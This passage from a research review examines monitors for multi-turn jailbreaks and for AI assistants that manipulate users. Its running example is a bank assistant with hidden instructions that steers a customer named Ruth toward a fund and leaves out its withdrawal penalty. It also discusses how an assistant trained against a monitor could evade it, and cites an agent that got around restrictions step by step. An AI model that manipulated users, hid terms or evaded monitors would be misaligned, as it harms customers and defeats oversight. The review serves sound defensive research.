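| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained encoder, turns averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
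| Trained encoder, turns compared, no word lookup | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The study has no single-turn baseline. The closest comparison is for Llama 3.3, which performed almost the same with four turns as with the whole conversation. Like Llama Guard in the TurnGate study, it gained little from context it had not been trained to use.

The fourth row is the most useful for judging whether order matters, because that version averages the summaries of all the turns, so shuffling the turns can't change its result. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that training on similar conversations accounts for much of the full detector's lead over the language models. Its AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full detector.

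The full detector caught 16.5 percentage points more jailbreaks than the average did, but its use of order is only one possible reason. It can also give some turns more weight than others and examine individual words. In 12% of the test jailbreaks, a single harmful message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation. Averaging dilutes that message, but a monitor that took the highest score of any turn might catch it without using order.

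The second network gets the order of the turns only from the position numbers attached to them. Retraining it without those numbers would be a cleaner test and easy to run. The retrained network could still weigh and compare turns but would have no information about which came first.

The Zscaler researchers report that the network gives more weight to later turns in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, which they interpret as a learned sensitivity to escalation. It might also mean that more of the jailbreaks in their sample were long, because a conversation that ends at turn 8 has no later turns to weight.

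The test set includes sensible controls, such as 278 harmless conversations of more than 20 turns and 190 harmless discussions of security testing. But the study gives one false-alarm rate for all the harmless conversations together, so a weakness on either group, or on real conversations, could go unnoticed. About 2,800 of the 8,182 harmless examples are real chats from the WildChat collection, and about 4,200 are synthetic. The training set also drew on WildChat, so these chats don't test the detector on an unfamiliar source. More than half of the jailbreaks are synthetic conversations made for the project.

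To detect manipulation, the detector would have to keep the assistant's final turn, which it now drops before it decides. In Ruth's conversation, dropping that turn would remove turn 8, the only turn that mentions the fund.

### When a path is only a count

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treats a conversation as a path. It converts each message into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where messages with similar words or meanings lie close together, and connects the points in order. It then measures the path's total length, the distance between its ends, how direct it is, whether it loops back, and when unusual jumps occur. Two simple classifiers use these measurements to predict whether an attack will succeed.

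The data are 7,525 simulated attacks on four models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. The data include no harmless conversations, so the study can show whether paths separate successful attacks from failed ones, but not whether they can be used to detect attacks.

At first the classifiers looked almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.991. But attacks stopped when they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always continued to the limit of eight. (A turn in this study is a user message plus the reply.) The classifiers could therefore predict the outcome from the number of turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed that number from the data, the AUROC didn't change, because the classifiers could use the length of the path instead.

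Suppose every message lies one unit from the previous one. Three exchanges contain six messages, with five steps between them, so the path is 5 units long. Eight exchanges contain 16 messages, so the path is 15 units long. A classifier that predicts success for any path shorter than 10 units would do very well, even though it uses no information about where the conversation went.

To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut them all to the first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Using a simple statistical model, they attribute about 95% of the original separation between successes and failures to length. The remaining signal isn't accurate enough for a monitor to act on alone, since the published precision and recall imply that the classifiers wrongly predicted success for 40–46% of the failed attacks.

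The cut also changed the sample, keeping all the failures but only about 12% of the successes, since the rest had ended sooner. The remaining result therefore applies only to slow successes.

The identity of the target model could also explain what remains. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against one model and about 80% against two others. If the models write in different styles, a path may partly reveal which model is answering, and so how likely the attack is to work. Testing each model separately would control for this.

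From the first two turns alone, the path measurements had an AUROC of 0.61, while Llama Guard, used as a per-turn classifier, was at chance. With all six turns, the path measurements reached 0.70 and Llama Guard 0.58. This is one of the few direct comparisons with single-turn scoring, but Llama Guard was trained to detect harmful content, not to predict which attacks would succeed.

Data on manipulation could easily have the same flaw. A sales conversation may end soon after the customer agrees but continue if the customer keeps objecting. A detector trained to recognise successful manipulation might then learn to associate short conversations with success.

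### Paths inside the model

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, draws the path from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. After each user message, the detector runs the conversation so far through the model and records the activations from one layer. For Gemma 3 27B, that is 5,376 numbers. It then calculates five features of the path:

- the distance moved since the previous user message
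- the similarity in direction between the two sets of activations
- the total distance moved so far
- the change in step length
- the average step length

A classifier made of decision trees takes the activations and these five features, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

On 797 synthetic conversations kept out of training, a monitor using only the activations caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the path features raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless conversations. The harmless conversations shared subjects with the attacks, such as hacking and industrial control systems, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the result.

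The 76.2% baseline already includes context, however, because the model has processed all the earlier turns by the time the detector records its activations. The path features add 17.6 points to that baseline, so the gain isn't measured against a per-turn classifier.

This gain may come partly from conversation length. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features because it could reveal how long the conversation was, and detection improved by 1.2 points. But the total distance divided by the average step length is exactly the number of steps, so a classifier with both features can still recover the turn number, at least roughly.

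Without the activations, the path features caught 87–93% of attacks, depending on the model, but wrongly flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations.

False alarms on real conversations were a much bigger problem. A detector trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. Kulkarni then added some of these chats to the training data, along with attacks from a third source. On a mixed test set, the best version caught 89.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless conversations.

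The mixed score hides a large difference between sources. The same version caught 95.5% of the synthetic attacks and all of those from the third source, but only 55.3% of the real ones. It flagged 5.4% of the harmless real chats and 2.0% of the harmless synthetic ones. That works out to 4.6% overall, about twice the reported false positive rate, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The retrained detectors don't seem to flag conversations just for being long. Among real chats with more than 20 user turns, they caught 31–42% of attacks and flagged at most 2.9% of harmless conversations. Both rates were lower than for short chats. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless chats also cover a lot of distance, which makes an attack stand out less.

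Simpler detectors did worse on the mixed set. PromptGuard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, caught 19.8% of attacks and flagged 16.1% of harmless conversations. A classifier trained on word frequencies in the same data caught 95.1% of attacks but flagged 58.6% of harmless conversations.

As with TurnGate, the choice of labels strongly affected the results. On synthetic data, a detector trained with a single label for each conversation caught every attack but flagged 50–59% of harmless conversations. Training with separate labels for harmless, steering and openly harmful turns cut that to 0.5–2%, and the detector still caught 96–98% of attacks. A single label marks the friendly opening of an attack as harmful, so the detector learns to flag friendly openings. Labelling every assistant turn in Ruth's conversation as manipulative would likewise mislabel turn 2, which only sympathises with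 her.

A bank that hosts its own model could use this method, but an outside monitor usually couldn't, because the method needs access to the model's activations. Each model also needs its own detector. For detecting manipulation, activations might have an advantage over the transcript. The model processes its hidden instructions along with the conversation, so its activations may contain traces of a purpose that Ruth never sees. Kulkarni's detector was trained only on users attacking models, so this advantage is still a guess.

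### Context, accumulation or order?

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that context helps detection. It compares detectors on attacks designed to spread the signs of manipulation over several turns. Detectors that read one turn had an F1 of at most 0.40, and those based on a language model only 0.26. Reading three consecutive turns worked better, and a detector that used features of the whole interaction did better still.

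Context helps detect gradual attacks, but the paper's F1 scores exaggerate how much. The single-turn language-model detectors had an AUROC of 0.85, well above chance. This suggests that single turns carry some of the signal, although the paper concludes that no text classifier can recover it from one turn at a time. The detectors' F1 was low because they flagged only 15% of attacks. All of those flags were correct, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more attacks, with some false alarms.

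Much of the rest seems to come from accumulation. The averaged version of the Zscaler detector has no information about order but gets most of the way to the full version's AUROC, and TurnGate's target is a running total of what the user has learned.

Whether the order of turns should help a detector depends on the type of attack. *TRACE* (2026), another defence that reads the whole dialogue, uses one label for requests that move from the general to the specific and another for separate parts that add up to something harmful. Order defines the first type but doesn't matter for the second. A detector's average score over both types would therefore understate how much order helps with the first and overstate how much it helps with the second.

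None of the four main studies isolates the effect of turn order. The Zscaler detector's 16.5-point gain over averaging includes the benefits of weighting turns and examining words, and the 17.6-point gain from activation paths may partly reflect conversation length. The AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 in PsychoPass is not affected by differences in the number of turns, but it measures how well the method predicts which attacks succeed. Order may well contribute to all three results, but by an unknown amount.

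Synthetic data could inflate even the total gain from reading a conversation. *DriftNet* (2026) looks for injected instructions in the logs of AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Its simulated settings have regularities that may reveal the answer, so the paper proposes retesting with names removed and on unseen settings. It calls logged traffic from real agents the decisive test. For an assistant like Ruth's, the equivalent would be real customer conversations, most of them harmless and many about money.

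## How can a sequence monitor be tested fairly, and where would it raise false alarms?

Nobody has yet run all five kinds of monitor on the same manipulative conversations, but most of the methods needed to do so already exist. Several come from studies unrelated to manipulation.

### Matching the conversations

The test needs conversations in which researchers gave the assistant a hidden aim and checked that the assistant acted on it. Each should be paired with a harmless conversation that has the same customer, opening message and number of turns. Both conversations in a pair must go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise a monitor could learn to recognise the customer.

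Length can make a monitor's score misleading. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that try to predict when a language model will get stuck repeating itself. Every failed response ran to the maximum length, so a rule that checked only for this had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it could never give advance warning. A length-only rule takes almost no compute to run on the manipulation data, and if it beats chance there, the matching on length has failed.

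Cutting every conversation to the same length loses data and can change the sample, as it did in PsychoPass. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) instead lengthens conversations, using a language model to insert one exchange at a time without changing the goal or topic. But the model is instructed to add more build-up to harmful conversations and more technical detail to benign ones, so a detector might learn to recognise the padding. Using the same instructions for both would reduce this risk.

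### Comparing the monitors

All five monitors should use the same base model and the same training conversations. The test also needs a sixth monitor, an order-blind copy of the sequence model that reads the same turns without information about their positions.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Per-turn classifier and context-aware turn classifier | Earlier turns change how a reply should be read |
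| Highest single score and count-based monitor | Weak signs add up over a conversation |
| Count-based monitor and order-blind copy | Some combinations of moves matter, in any order |
| Order-blind copy and sequence model | The order of the moves matters |
| Sequence model and whole-transcript judge | The wording holds evidence that the sequence model loses, or the reverse |

A fair comparison requires every monitor to have the same false-alarm rate per conversation. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), detectors of manipulative assistants raised almost no false alarms but missed 73% of cases on average. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score and a threshold cut the misses to 20%. That result used the threshold that worked best, but a fair test would set the threshold beforehand on separate conversations.

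Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do that. Given *n* harmless conversations for calibration, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 calibration conversations and a target of 1%, the monitor is allowed up to nine false alarms. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 conversations even if the monitor raises none. The rule keeps the expected false-alarm rate within the target if future conversations resemble the calibration set. In experiments on maths problems and harmful chats, one fixed threshold did about as well as more elaborate sequential tests and raised alarms earlier. A sequence model for manipulation should have to outperform an equally simple method.

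### Shuffling without fooling oneself

*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), a study of training data for chatbots, shuffles conversations to different degrees by swapping neighbouring question-and-answer pairs, moving larger blocks, or separating questions from their answers. Comparing a monitor's results on these shuffles would show whether it needs anything beyond message-reply pairs.

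A monitor trained on ordinary conversations may also do badly on shuffled ones just because they differ from its training data. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026), which studies how the meaning of an utterance builds up, therefore retrains its classifier on shuffled data. If the retrained classifier does as well as the original, the original was probably relying on something other than order, such as a word common to one class.

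A model may do equally well on ordered and shuffled conversations because order carries little information or because the model can't use it. Either could explain why, in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020), models trained on ordered and on shuffled dialogue differed by at most 2% on average. To tell these explanations apart, a test on manipulation needs a positive control, such as invented two-act conversations like the earlier ones, where the two kinds differ in little besides order. If a sequence model fails on those, its failure on realistic conversations doesn't show that order carries little information there.

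The words can also reveal the original order. Turn 8 of Ruth's conversation refers to her family's security, so a model could work out from shuffled text that turn 4 came earlier. This is a reason to shuffle act labels as well as text, because labels contain no such references. *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (2020) shuffled its training and test data and had a network recover the original order as an extra task. This rarely helped the network label utterances, but it helped somewhat with persuasion strategies, which weakly suggests that order matters more in persuasion than in other talk.

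*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) comes closest to changing order alone. It rearranged users' personal disclosures to a chatbot while keeping their average depth, the depth of the deepest one and its position the same. Order made a significant difference in 5 of 416 comparisons for disclosures that deepened over the conversation, and in 1 of 416 for those that became shallower. If order had no effect, uncorrected tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 21 significant differences in each set. But the position of the deepest disclosure is itself part of the order, so researchers studying manipulation would have to decide in advance whether to hold the position of the sales pitch fixed.

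### Which result would settle the question

If the sequence model and its order-blind copy disagree on 10% of 1,000 manipulative conversations, the standard error of the difference in recall is about √(0.10 / 1,000), or one percentage point. The 95% interval is then the measured difference plus or minus about two points.

Before the test, researchers should choose the smallest gain worth having, for example three points. If the sequence model gained six points, with an interval from four to eight, and that gain disappeared when both models were retrained on shuffled exchanges, the result would show that order matters. A gain of half a point, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.5, would refute the claim that order gives a useful improvement on these conversations, provided the sequence model had passed the positive control. A gain of two points would leave the question open.

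The monitor should be tested on assistants that supplied none of its training data. Shen, Wei and colleagues trained TurnGate on conversations with GPT-5.2 and found that it also reduced successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Transfer is probably harder for manipulation, because the monitor has to judge the assistant's own behavior, which varies between models.

### How early the alarm comes

De Negri and colleagues allowed each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of healthy responses, then compared when it first raised an alarm with when the repetition began. On two of three language models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (words or parts of words) before the repetition. On the third, it usually came too late. Monitors with equal AUROCs differed widely in how well they warned of repetition.

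A natural deadline for catching manipulation is the turn that makes the request, which is turn 8 for Ruth. An alarm on that turn is still in time if the bank checks replies before sending them. The most informative figure is the share of all manipulative conversations caught by that deadline. Schirmer and colleagues instead report the average delay among the cases a monitor catches, and a monitor that catches only obvious cases can look quick on that measure.

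Ruth's conversation ends with the request, so an alarm on any turn would count as early. Some test conversations should therefore continue well past the request. De Negri and colleagues also compare each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate, which shows how many early warnings are due to chance.

### Honest conversations that prepare the ground

A sequence monitor will seem accurate if the harmless conversations in the test are all on simple topics such as recipes. The hard cases are honest conversations in which someone uses earlier turns to prepare for a request or a conclusion. A tutor asks a series of questions whose answers commit the student to a theorem. A coach gets a client to name a goal before asking what she will do this week, and a car dealer asks about the family before recommending the larger model. Negotiators often agree on principles before they discuss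 figures.

Motivational interviewing is a well-documented example. In this counselling method, the counsellor tries to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing, which practitioners call change talk. Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues (2021), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, coded 109 telephone sessions with 24 heart patients, with a kappa of 0.82 between coders. Change talk made up 39% of patients' statements overall. It followed 66% of the coaches' questions about quitting and 76% of the remarks in which a coach reflected a patient's thoughts about quitting back to them.

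A monitor looking for questions that draw out a commitment would find plenty here. The patients, however, had chosen a programme to help them stop smoking, so they knew what the coach was aiming for. (One coach led 72 of the sessions, so the exact percentages may partly reflect her or his style.)

The coding scheme has labels for asking permission and for stressing that the decision is the patient's, which could help a monitor recognise honest groundwork. The monitor would have to identify these statements from the coach's words, because the patients' responses don't reveal them. Change talk followed only 19% of statements in the group that includes these two labels. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, a study of counselling for substance use, likewise found that statements in the method's approved style made change talk no more likely (an odds ratio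 of 1.02).

The 259 counselling sessions used in *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) could also serve as test material. They average 42 turns, and trained annotators rated 155 of them as high quality and 104 as low. The low-quality sessions may be more useful for testing false alarms, because the counsellors in them confront clients and push advice without any apparent hidden aim.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measure influence by how much better a language model predicts one person's words when it can read what the other has said. Influence from therapist to client was 1.62 bits per token in low-quality counselling and 0.76 in high-quality counselling, though individual sessions varied a lot. In 300 open appeals for charity, influence was 1.70 from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction, and the persuader had more influence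 in 98% of the conversations. A monitor that treated one-sided influence as manipulation would wrongly flag nearly all of these appeals. The measure was also lower for turns that used the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares for a larger one, so the monitor might miss those turns.

All these recordings are of people, so researchers would also need chatbots to play the tutor, the counsellor and the open seller. They would need many conversations, too. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* tested its detector on 76 harmless conversations that resemble the start of a scam. The detector raised five false alarms, or 6.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 14.5%. It flagged none of the ten genuine bank alerts, but with only ten conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true false-alarm rate is still about 26%. Showing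 with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

### A benign twin for Ruth's conversation

The hardest test case keeps all of Ruth's messages and the same order of acts by the assistant, but removes the hidden aim.

| Turn | Manipulative assistant | Honest twin | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sympathises | Sympathises | Nothing |
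| 4 | Asks whether her family's security matters most | Asks the same, and explains that the answer affects how quickly she may need the money | She knows why it is asking |
| 6 | Says her friends may not know her whole situation | Says the same, and suggests telling them about her mother's care and asking again | She can check the doubt herself |
| 8 | Recommends the fund and offers to open an account today | Recommends another easy-access account, gives its terms and what the bank gains, and offers to open it or wait | Complete terms, a disclosed interest and room to refuse |

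A sequence model that uses only act labels has to give both twin conversations the same score, because they contain the same acts in the same order. Twins can therefore show whether a monitor wrongly flags groundwork as manipulation, but they can't show whether the order of acts helps it detect manipulation. To test that, we also need manipulative and honest conversations in which the same acts come in different orders.

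Counting the cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for wouldn't separate the twins either, because turn 6 raises mild doubt about Ruth's friends in both versions. Other cues depend on facts outside the conversation. The researchers, for example, define a promise as false if the speaker can't ensure the reward and it is very unlikely to arrive. If the bank gave its monitor the product terms and a list of commissions, even a per-turn classifier could detect that turn 8 omits the withdrawal penalty. In cases like Ruth's, this information would probably help more than a better model of the sequence.

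The twins introduce a new confound because the Harbour Income Fund appears only in the manipulative version. The test set should therefore also include conversations in which an assistant honestly recommends the fund to customers who can lock their money away, and others in which an assistant has a hidden aim to sell the easy-access account. Annotators should see all of these mixed together. The *Survivor* annotators told Khanna and colleagues that annotators who see too few harmless examples risk seeing manipulation where there is none.

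### How many flags would be right

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative and every monitor catches 90% of the manipulative ones. If a per-turn classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39.5% of harmless conversations with 50 assistant turns (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The table gives the results for 100,000 conversations of this length.

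| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.5% (1% per reply) | 39,460 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

To bring its false alarms down to 1% of conversations, the per-turn classifier could wrongly flag only about one reply in 5,000.

The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which customers get flagged. Suppose 5% of the bank's conversations involve honest groundwork, and the monitor flags 15% of these but only 0.3% of other harmless conversations. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, but nearly three quarters of its false alarms involve customers who were getting careful advice.

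One in 1,000 is a guess, but a reasonable one for a general chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. The most common severe problem they measured, the potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. They did not measure manipulation itself.

The rate could be far higher at Ruth's bank, where every customer talks to an assistant with the same instructions. Those shared instructions also make a bad assistant easier to detect than a bad conversation. In 1,000 conversations with an honest assistant, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten flags, give or take three. If the assistant manipulated 3% of its customers, the same monitor would raise about 37 flags, of which about 27 would be correct. Even before anyone reviewed the flags, that total would be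 a clear reason to inspect the assistant's instructions. The monitor's flags need a baseline from honest assistants doing similar work, because conversations about savings may set off more false alarms than conversations about lost cards.

*Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about detecting AI agents that knowingly break their rules. It proposes flagging 0.1% of real traffic and reviewing the flags by hand, which gives the precision directly. Recall is much harder to measure. In the middle row of the table, the ten missed cases are among 98,911 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read almost 10,000 to find one. Researchers therefore have to estimate recall from planted cases. Users' ratings won't replace planted cases, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with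 moderate or severe potential for harm.

### Cost, separate sessions and evasion

A second model that reads along adds computation to every reply. Schirmer and colleagues tried to detect wrong maths answers without that extra computation, by using the first model's own confidence in its words. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, this caught around half the wrong answers, while a separate checking model caught more than 90%. A bank could run a monitor that needs little computation on every conversation and pass the most suspicious 5% to a judge that reads the whole transcript. But the judge can't catch manipulation in conversations that the first monitor doesn't pass on, and Ruth's mild conversation might be one of them.

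Influence can also build up over separate sessions. If the assistant asks about Ruth's family on Monday and mentions the fund on Friday, neither transcript contains both the groundwork and the request. Sharma and colleagues analysed only single transcripts because of privacy restrictions. Linking sessions would mean keeping more information about customers, very few of whom have been manipulated.

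A false alarm can expose a customer's private life, since a reviewer may read what Ruth wrote about her mother. Removing such details before review would protect her privacy, but the reviewer could then no longer see why the fund is wrong for her. The consequences can be more serious when a monitor is looking for dangerous users. OpenAI investigates conversations further if they show signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

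The monitor will become less reliable if developers train the assistant to lower its score. In the earlier example with two acts, an assistant that learned to repeat its previous act exactly half the time would leave no evidence in its transitions and could still push the fund. Training can change such habits, as Zhan and colleagues showed when they made small models less repetitive. It would be wise to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking.

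*Misalignment classifiers* warns that testers who deliberately try to fool a classifier for a vague concept tend to produce transcripts that are ambiguous even to people. For example, if testers soften turn 6 until the monitor misses it, that turn may no longer be manipulative. Measuring a concrete outcome would help, such as whether a simulated customer who needs her money within two years ends up buying the fund.

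### What developers have published

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described safeguards that use more than a single message to address self-harm, violence, sycophancy and the actions of AI agents. None of the company posts discussed here describes a live monitor that detects when a model manipulates its users.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports training ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that are kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns. In difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. The post gives no starting rates, so a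 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a monitor that relied on them would inherit some errors.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads everything an agent has done so far and can pause the session. OpenAI built it after an internal model got around restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The design would suit a manipulation monitor, but this one checks whether an agent is breaking its user's rules or other safety limits, and in Ruth's case the assistant is following the bank's instructions.

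In December 2025, Anthropic described its safeguards for users' wellbeing, including a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and can display a banner with sources of help. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The scenarios differ in more than length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of extra turns.

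Anthropic's work on sycophancy is closer to the problem of manipulation. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another grades the transcript. The second model is a whole-transcript judge, used for testing rather than monitoring real conversations. Anthropic's broader safety evaluations also include extended conversations, which models grade, and people check the grades.

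In another Anthropic test, a model continues a real conversation that an older model began, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the sycophancy conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. A tester could use the same method on Ruth's conversation by having a new assistant take over after turn 7, without the bank's instructions, and checking whether it still recommends the fund.
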